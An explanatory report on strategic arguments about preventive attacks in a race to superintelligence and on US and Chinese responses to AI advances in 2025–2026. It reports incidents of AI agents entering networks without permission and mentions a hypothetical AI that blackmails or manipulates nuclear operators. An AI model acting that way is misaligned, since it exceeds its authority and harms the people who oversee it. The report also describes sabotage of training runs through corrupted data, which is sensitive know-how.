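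## Strategic studies of a leap to far more capable AI

Strategists have tried to work out what a government would do if a rival were on the verge of superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some conclude that it would attack. No government has yet faced this decision, so there are no past cases to test these conclusions against. Readers can judge only whether the premises are plausible and whether the conclusions follow from them.

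### The case for expecting an attack

Rivals would fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring that the leader can get its way through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. If the leader then uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival, the paper calls this "trampling."

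*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how such a lead could arise. In its example, an AI can do first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies of it. The copies design a better generation, which designs the next, in a loop the paper calls an intelligence recursion. If the loop made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. The leading state could then turn its systems to weapons research. Some results might give it "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Others might give it a "strategic monopoly" by removing its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

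A rival that saw this coming would face an extreme version of the commitment problem in the bargaining models, because nobody could punish the leader for breaking its promises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning to argue against proposals for an American race to superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of the race expect, other states would probably see it as a threat to their survival, and the race would be likely to cause a great-power conflict.

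An attack would seem worthwhile to the rival's leaders only if they believed that the other side's lead would be decisive, that it would last, that they could see it coming in time, that an attack would stop it, that they could bear the retaliation, and that they could not trust any promise from the other side. If they gave each of these six premises a 70% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, the chance that all six hold would be about 12% (0.7⁶). Frightened leaders might still attack on those odds.

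### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

Burdette and Demelash base their judgement that preventive war over AGI is unlikely on a framework of four variables. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the variables and the main findings in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

The expected shift in the balance of power gets the most attention. Leaders face the most pressure to attack if they believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the trailing state has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

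The second variable is how well different preventive strategies would work. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, destroying them could delay it for a long time. Developers could reduce this vulnerability by building dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity. The same measures affect the third variable, the effort and risk of attacking, because an attacker would have to hit more targets to cause the same delay. The risks include retaliation and general war.

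The last variable is the belief in foreclosed options, which means leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger. This belief explains why the same shift in power can frighten one country and not another. An American breakthrough would leave Britain and China equally far behind, but Britain would have much less reason to expect ruinous demands.

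Leaders would see an attack as worthwhile only if they believed that the shift was decisive and irreversible, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. These beliefs are hard to hold together, because enemies who are committed to a state's destruction and close to overwhelming power seem likely to retaliate. That is a good reason to rate the risk of an attack as low, although this is a judgement, not a numerical estimate.

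Their revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, again finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI no longer has to guess what the technology can do and may have new tools that make an attack easier. If so, a debate about whether China would bomb an American laboratory leaves out the danger that whoever builds AGI first will attack the runner-up.

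Beliefs matter more than technology in this framework, so teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, as Clark points out. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House volume on the AGI race, advises a state that leads the race not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival is insecure, though he admits that companies seeking investment have strong incentives to oversell it. RAND's summary *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

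### Would the lead be decisive and lasting?

Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and how far ahead the first country to build it would be. In the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume AGI in the early to mid-2030s, Mueller does not expect it before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks it is 15 to 30 years away. A government that believes Brundage has much less time to gather evidence before acting than one that believes Kreps.

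The same writers mostly doubt that one country would be far ahead for long. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time. Brundage thinks other states will stay close behind by default because AI companies cannot yet protect their systems from theft by skilled government hackers, so computing power will be the followers' main limit. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think a recursion could give the leader an advantage that lasts for years or indefinitely. The main disagreement is whether AI research will speed up so much that stealing a month-old system is no longer useful.

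A state with a technical lead in AI must still turn it into a military one. Fearon argues in the Perry World House volume that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. Mueller similarly assumes that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Both arguments are weaker if AI also automates the factories and much of the administration, but a rival would probably see some of that automation happening.

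Fearon thinks that even enormous economic growth would not let the leader in AI conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can overpower the weaker. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country can lose on the battlefield and still outbid its opponent if it cares more about the result. A decisive advantage over such a country would therefore require a way to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

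### Could AI defeat second-strike forces?

AI might threaten nuclear forces by helping an attacker find them, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down their missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues include all of these, or similar capabilities, among their possible superweapons. Their examples are a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that locates mobile launchers, and a missile defence that stops an enemy from striking back.

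Fearon replies that too many things would have to go right at once for a first strike to succeed. Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the results are independent, the attacker has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. Raising the 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of destroying them all to 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of nuclear retaliation.

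The attacker would also need to know that the 99.9% figure was right. It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts, and nobody can rehearse a strike on a rival's whole arsenal even once. AI could improve simulations of such a strike, but a simulation cannot reveal a hidden launcher that its designers don't know about.

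Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) adds that the defender can use AI too, and that it may help deception more than detection. If the 200 launchers move among 1,800 decoys and the attacker's AI correctly classifies 95% of each, the attacker will still mistake 10 launchers for decoys and waste weapons on 90 decoys. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys, which cost less than launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI-generated deception as a superweapon, but it could also protect a weaker state's deterrent.

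Fearon largely agrees with Geist. But decoys have to fool the attacker's AI, so if a state is far behind in AI, its decoys may stop working, perhaps without its knowledge.

A cyberattack on the command system could disable many launchers through one flaw, so the attacker would not need to find every weapon. The probabilities in the example would then no longer be independent, and complete success would be more likely. Fearon answers that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. He thinks states can protect the most important links by disconnecting systems from outside networks and combining encryption with random codes on paper. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's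 five worst problems if such an AI existed.

Missile defence seems even less promising to him than a first strike. An opponent could use decoys, hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit. If missiles became useless, the opponent could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, perhaps along drug trafficking routes. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. If the oceans became transparent, the United States could protect some of its submarines by moving them to Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

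Fearon makes a convincing case that a determined nuclear power can keep some ability to retaliate, but some of his countermeasures would make the world more dangerous. Hidden bombs in foreign cities would leave governments little time to investigate an accident. New forces take time to build, and a rival might fear that its deterrent will fail before they are ready. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces as now arranged. He doubts that leaders would calmly plan such a strike and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

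### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of superintelligence could keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state can expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, so no state makes one. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend.

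The threat consists of increasingly serious actions, starting with espionage and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data, degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. A state could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. The most serious actions are attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

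They also propose ways to keep a crisis from escalating. Governments would make sure that everyone understood the escalation ladder, put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They model the last proposal on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, which could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.

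MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with secure nuclear forces can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before the rival's project succeeds, since afterwards it may be too late. MAIM therefore gives a worried government a reason to act early and on weaker evidence.

### Objections to MAIM and the authors' answers

Mazarr calls MAIM compelling but wants an alternative to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if a government can detect a dangerous project, knows when to act against it, and can stop it without starting a war.

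Detection would be difficult. Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, thinks governments can estimate a rival's computing power but will find it hard to verify how it is used. Vaynman and Volpe add that inspections thorough enough to verify this could expose commercial and military secrets.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that at most of them one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. For inspections, they suggest an AI that examines a rival's code on site and reports only whether the project follows the rules. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also expects China to track American progress closely, because American security will probably be too weak to stop it. But it adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.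 Beijing could have good intelligence about an American project and still not believe it was dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues' reliance on spying also conflicts with another part of their strategy. They want AI companies to improve their security so that terrorists cannot steal dangerous models, but many of the same measures would keep out the foreign spies on whom MAIM depends. Inspections would solve this problem, but getting both governments to accept them is much harder than making a threat.

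Kreps draws a different conclusion from the lack of information. She thinks the long, unclear period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, so moving quickly might be safer. Her argument assumes that governments can see test results, the size of training runs or similar signs of progress. It seems to depend mainly on that assumption, since a fast race in secret would leave rivals just as uncertain about each other's progress and give them less time to learn about it.

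Even with good intelligence, a government would not know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues treat fully autonomous AI research as the dangerous step and distinguish it from research that AI only assists. But a company may automate its research one task at a time, with no clear point at which it becomes fully autonomous. The ladder lists actions a state might take but does not specify which of its rival's actions would justify them.

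Drawing a precise line also has disadvantages. Mueller notes that explicit red lines make threats more believable but let an opponent safely approach the line, and leaders dislike giving up their freedom to decide. Brundage comes closer to an answer by proposing that governments agree on safety and security standards, verify compliance, and punish violations with measures that could range from trade penalties to disabling chips remotely and, in extreme cases, military action. A violation would then break a rule both sides had accepted, rather than a limit one side had privately set. However, governments would need to agree on this before a crisis began.

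Dispersed computing makes sabotage less effective. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is already difficult to attack because it is large and varied. Destroying one site might delay one company while its competitors carried on. Hendrycks and colleagues respond to a related objection, that a state could bury its data centres. They say this would take three to five times as long as normal construction, cost several hundred billion dollars and still leave the project open to insiders and hackers. This is a good argument against relying on bunkers, but it does not address dispersal. They acknowledge that AI development may one day require less centralisation and suggest that inspections could help then, but the threat of sabotage would be much weaker by that point.

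The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. A state that loses a data centre to a missile will want to respond, and the attacker may have to strike again as the victim rebuilds. Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mazarr, have also pointed out that a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI project to stop its rival's. If so, a threat to retaliate in kind would not deter it, and the leading state would have to threaten something worse.

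Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this danger by expanding the range of cyberattacks, some of which would leave few signs. They note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. But hidden sabotage is hard to reconcile with their requirement that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge. And if sabotage can be hidden, a government whose training run failed by accident might blame a rival. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended deterrence by arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (quoted by Patell and Guest), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If no assurance is possible, threats may be the best option left. The argument for MAIM therefore depends heavily on whether the leader can credibly assure its rivals that it won't use ASI against them.

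### Demonstrated restraint

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained the power to do so. Restraint in this sense means promising how it would use its lead and finding ways to make that promise believable. It doesn't require the United States to slow down or give up superintelligence.

They identify two problems that make such a promise harder to believe than an ordinary one. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may no longer deter it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore make the same promise and break it after gaining a decisive advantage. The type shift problem is that intentions change, because elections bring in new leaders and power may corrupt the old ones. A rival that believed the current American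 president could therefore still fear the next one.

Public promises are especially weak because the usual penalties for breaking them, at home or abroad, might not apply. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. Other states usually enforce promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a country with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation.

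Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible rather than just discourage it. The nearer-term measures they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide a model's behaviour, and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. A guarantee built into the technology would be more likely than a speech to survive a change of president, but the rival would still have to verify that the safeguard was there and that the United States could not remove it.

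A state can more easily reassure a rival of its restraint when the rival is unsure that the state will gain a decisive advantage. In a hypothetical example, a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will gain it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 10%. If the rival would attack at any danger above 5%, measures that cut the 40% to 10% would prevent an attack by lowering the danger to 2.5%. But if the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same measures would leave the danger at 10% and fail. A partly believable promise of restraint can therefore keep the peace early in the race but may stop being enough as the leader gets closer to success.

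Reassuring an adversary is in one sense a concession, if the United States gives up a real ability to coerce its rivals. Patell and Guest argue that the United States would do this for its own benefit, to avoid a terrible war, much as it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability instead of victory. Reassurance is also difficult in practice because private companies are building the technology. Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, so a government promise that did not cover the companies might reassure nobody.

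### Resilience and the question of an acceptable alternative

The AGI Rideout strategy requires less trust because it works whether or not a rival keeps its promises. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however the race turns out and to keep the country's options open. A country that can ride out a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. A government can also begin this work without anyone's permission.

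A fearful rival needs a tolerable alternative to war, and each of the three remedies offers a different one. Under MAIM, the rival can block the leader's project through sabotage, but only while sabotage works and the leader tolerates it. Restraint offers survival under a stronger power. That might be the best outcome available to a state already far behind, if it believes the guarantee. Rideout helps the rival only if it can adopt something similar. China could disperse its computing and protect its nuclear forces, but a smaller country without nuclear weapons might have no comparable option.

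Resilience can also have opposite effects depending on what a country protects. A trailing state that protects its nuclear forces can wait more safely. Protecting the leading state's data centres makes an attack on them less effective, which may discourage the rival from trying, but it also makes limited sabotage harder. In the earlier numerical example, making sabotage harder pushed a frightened state towards war. Burdette and Demelash's advice to harden data centres is therefore safest when the rival still has a secure deterrent and some reason to expect that it will be treated acceptably.

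Mueller warns in the Perry World House volume that a state cannot maximise both protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rival. If the United States buried its data centres, they would be harder to sabotage, but China would lose a means of holding Washington to its promises. However, Mueller thinks better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack would be desirable under any strategy. They would make secret sabotage riskier for the attacker and, if a training run failed, help the government affected avoid blaming the wrong country.

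## How governments have reacted to AI advances since 2025

Since January 2025, governments have had to respond to a cheap and capable Chinese model, an American model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, and a later American model that its developer placed in its highest category of cyber risk. They raced, restricted technology, strengthened their defences, accused each other and negotiated, but no known attack on an AI programme followed any of these advances. Some of what governments did was already under discussion before the advances, so it was not necessarily a response to them.

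### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. On several tests of mathematics and programming, R1 roughly matched o1, one of OpenAI's best models at the time. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the model R1 was built on at about $5.6 million, a figure that excluded earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

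President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik. But R1 narrowed an American lead without giving China an obvious new means of attack. Other governments mostly treated it as a data-security problem. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app within ten days, and Taiwan, Australia and South Korea soon barred it from some or all government devices. These bans protected users' data but did not limit how the Chinese armed forces could use the model.

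In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and copying the output of American models. The same month, the Trump administration began to require licences for exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. American officials had considered restricting the H20 before R1 appeared, so the licence requirement may not have been a response to R1, although it looks like one. Four days before Nvidia's shares fell, Trump had also ordered the plan that became *Winning the Race*, the American AI strategy of July 2025.

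In July 2025 the administration said it would allow H20 sales again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which made computing power part of trade bargaining. After R1, it was still unclear whether the chip controls worked. Critics could point to DeepSeek's success despite them, while supporters could cite its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had named the shortage of advanced chips as the company's main problem.

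### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave selected companies and software maintainers access so they could fix such flaws before attackers found them.

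The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported within days that Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so it did not show how the model would perform against an opponent trying to stop it. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger.

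The first British and American responses were therefore to measure the capability and prepare defences against it. The model's limited release may have been less reassuring to other governments. Those whose companies had no access could not know which flaws American firms had found, or whether American intelligence agencies also knew about them.

### The Chinese security minister's article

China's most detailed official reaction came five months later from Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six AI risks and named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

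Chen's first concern was that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and turn people against the government. He also expected countries that lead in AI to cite national security as a reason to restrict technology and "monopolize" industry standards, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The second concern resembles the fear in bargaining models that a stronger rival will impose worse terms later, although Chen was writing about trade and technology rather than conquest.

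China's spy chief proposed tighter party control, stricter government oversight and military competition with countries such as the United States. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) describes his article as effectively drawing a red line before talks with Washington. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in the piece, thought Beijing would never trade data sovereignty or political security for a safety agreement. This red line limits what China will concede, but Gao did not identify an American AI advance that would lead China to use force.

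China was already acting on some of these concerns. Dima (2026) reports in *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* that the country's industry ministry had announced in July that it had found security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. China was also trying to spread AI quickly through its own economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of 2025, described by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*, covers science, industry, government and everyday life.

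A leader who thought China was running out of alternatives to war would have less reason to start such long programmes. Chen considered American AI dangerous, but he also listed many things China could do about it without using force. His article is a public statement, though, and the head of a security ministry has an interest in describing threats that call for more security. Chinese officials could be more or less alarmed in private.

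### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber risk. The company's 2025 safety framework defined this level, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

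Chen's article appeared twelve days after the announcement, but both American models he named were older. He may have written it before the announcement, so his choice of models does not prove that Chinese intelligence was behind. Official statements are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a government notices an advance.

It is hard to tie any government act to the Critical rating. OpenAI set the category, tested the model and announced the result, so foreign governments could do little to check the claim. Intrusions by AI agents gave officials something more concrete to discuss. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions one at the software platform Hugging Face and another that Australia reported at a government health data portal. In the portal case, Australia, an American ally, publicly blamed an American company's system.

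### Racing and restrictions during the talks

Governments continued to compete while they negotiated. On 30 September, five days after the White House announced an AI dialogue with China, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes Trump telling reporters in November, "whoever wins SI wins". The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so Trump was not necessarily referring to the far more capable systems that strategists call superintelligence.

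On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted US-based companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

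Trump also suggested that he might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such a policy would keep China behind without cutting it off, so China would not face a deadline like the one the oil embargo imposed on Japan. It would also give Beijing a reason to make its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they could buy under licence because China was trying to build its own supply.

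In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and linked them to cyberattacks. He argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because they provided the best defence. A Chinese official could use the same argument after reading about Mythos, and both countries would then race for reasons they considered defensive.

American allies do not always support US export restrictions. The Dutch foreign minister opposed a US bill that would tighten limits on exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and said the Netherlands should decide its own export controls. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that he and his Chinese counterpart also issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI.

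The table sorts the main acts by type and shows how strong the evidence is that an AI advance prompted each one.

| Act | Date | Type | Link to an AI advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several governments block or restrict DeepSeek | January–February 2025 | Access restriction | Clear |
| United States requires licences for H20 exports | April 2025 | Export restriction | Uncertain, because officials had considered it earlier |
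| United States allows H20 sales again | July 2025 | Negotiation | Weak; Lutnick linked it to rare-earth magnets |
| American officials meet bank leaders about Mythos | April 2026 | Hardening | Clear |
| Chen names two American models as threats | September 2026 | Public accusation, without a claim of attack | Clear |
| United States and China agree on an incident channel | September 2026 | Negotiation | Probably concerns AI accidents and attacks generally |
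| United States plans an Autonomous Warfare Command | September 2026 | Racing | No clear link to one model |
| United States restricts chips in overseas data centres | November 2026 | Export restriction | No clear link to one model |
| Bessent links Chinese models to cyberattacks | November 2026 | Public accusation | Clear, though he named no model |

The government actions most clearly linked to an AI advance were limited and mostly defensive. The larger decisions, such as the chip controls and the new command, were part of a longer competition that would probably have continued without any of the three models.

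### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue of the year in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Having economic officials in charge made it easier to discuss AI alongside tariffs and chips, but these officials do not command the forces that would respond to a serious cyberattack.

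Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. China announced the same arrangements the next day but called them an AI dialogue and an AI channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The next exchange would take place "by November" according to the American version and "in November" according to the Chinese one.

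The two leaders described their aims differently. Before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed on the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. In a crisis, two governments with different accounts of an agreement could each believe that the other had broken it.

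Neither announcement explained what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent entering websites or networks in the other country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, and then agree on how serious an event must be before one government notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both countries' leaders should learn quickly of an incident involving nuclear command systems.

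A channel is most useful when an incident is accidental. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power network, Washington could use the channel to say that nobody had ordered the intrusion and to explain how to stop the agent. But a government that had ordered the intrusion could say the same thing. Computer logs would make the denial more believable, though they might also reveal how the system worked. Triolo therefore thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

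In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, but he did not say that it was operating.

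The leaders discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, but it is less clear whether the separate official round of talks took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the round for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have publicly confirmed by the end of November that the round took place.

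US and Chinese military officers have separate channels. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These contacts might matter more than the AI dialogue if an AI system caused an incident between armed forces, but the published accounts of the two meetings do not mention AI.

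Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in a panel discussion that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He considered this an obstacle to cooperation. It may also encourage restraint, because a government that expects to close the gap by racing has less need to attack the country that is ahead.

### Human control, limits and a hotline

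After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Official Chinese accounts said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific military limits.

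The idea of keeping humans in charge of military AI extends a November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. One government could therefore comply with its own interpretation and still appear to the other to be cheating.

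Human involvement would also not prevent deliberate escalation. In the experimental war game about hacking nuclear command systems, people made every decision, and some of those who had the cyber exploit chose to use nuclear weapons. A rule requiring human control is more useful for preventing escalation caused by a machine misreading a radar signal than escalation by a leader who believes AI has made victory possible.

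Unofficial talks have produced more specific ideas. American and Chinese specialists convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and security since 2019, and have proposed limits on military AI and a hotline. Limits, such as a ban on AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems, would establish in advance which acts are unacceptable. During a crisis, leaders could use the hotline to find out whether someone had ordered such an act. Without agreed limits, leaders using the hotline might have to explain an act that one side considers routine and the other considers preparation for war.

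The official channel includes something like the hotline but no agreed limits yet. It makes political sense for communication to come first, because a government can promise to communicate without giving up or revealing much. Limits on military AI would require each government to give up options and, if the other side wanted proof, to open secret systems to inspection.

### AI in the 2026 Iran war

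The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data. He said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans made the final decisions about what to strike. Newspapers citing unnamed sources reported that the tools included Anthropic's Claude, but Cooper did not name any tools.

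Central Command also reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Many people shared the work, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. A single officer approving 1,000 targets in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each. With so many strikes in a day, "a human decided" can mean anything from a careful review to a quick approval of a machine's suggestion.

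Officials have confirmed no connection between AI and the decision to start the war. Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on Israel and Gulf states, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Heavy bombardment gave Iran ample reason to do this, whether or not AI had helped choose the targets.

AI may still have increased the war's intensity by letting American forces attack more targets each day. Public evidence doesn't show how many they could have attacked without it, so this effect is unconfirmed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war were still lacking. But he worried that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on machine recommendations.

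What other governments learned from the war may affect later crises. Dima reports that Chen wrote that American use of AI in the war showed that warfare had fundamentally changed, and that the side with better targeting algorithms could gain the initiative. Earlier Israeli attacks had already weakened Iran's air defences, so foreign observers could give AI too much credit, as they did with precision weapons after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

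### Why the absence of a known attack is weak evidence

Sabotage would be easier to hide than an open attack on a data centre, because it might look like a faulty chip or a failed training run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was not discovered until 2010, after it had begun operating. An AI company that suspected sabotage might also keep quiet to avoid alarming investors or revealing what it had been building.

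The lack of public reports is good evidence that no one has openly attacked a leading AI project since 2025, but poor evidence that no one has covertly sabotaged one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that sabotage has occurred, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the public would have learned of it. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 18%. If the analyst instead started with a 20% estimate of a missile strike, and thought there was a 99% chance that the public would know, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 0.25%.

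The theories of preventive war also predict an attack only when force could prevent a large and lasting loss of power. R1 was available for anyone to download, so bombing DeepSeek would not have removed it. Mythos and Astra seemed to improve cyber operations, but neither gave the United States a proven ability to disable China's nuclear forces. China could also respond by repairing software, building its own models and negotiating. Even a government willing to fight a preventive war could therefore have stayed at peace during these advances.

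Three cases would be too few to rule out a high rate of attack, even if each had been a fair test. If states attacked after 63% of such advances and the cases were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of no attack in all three. These cases were not independent, because they involved the same two main rivals and the same leaders.

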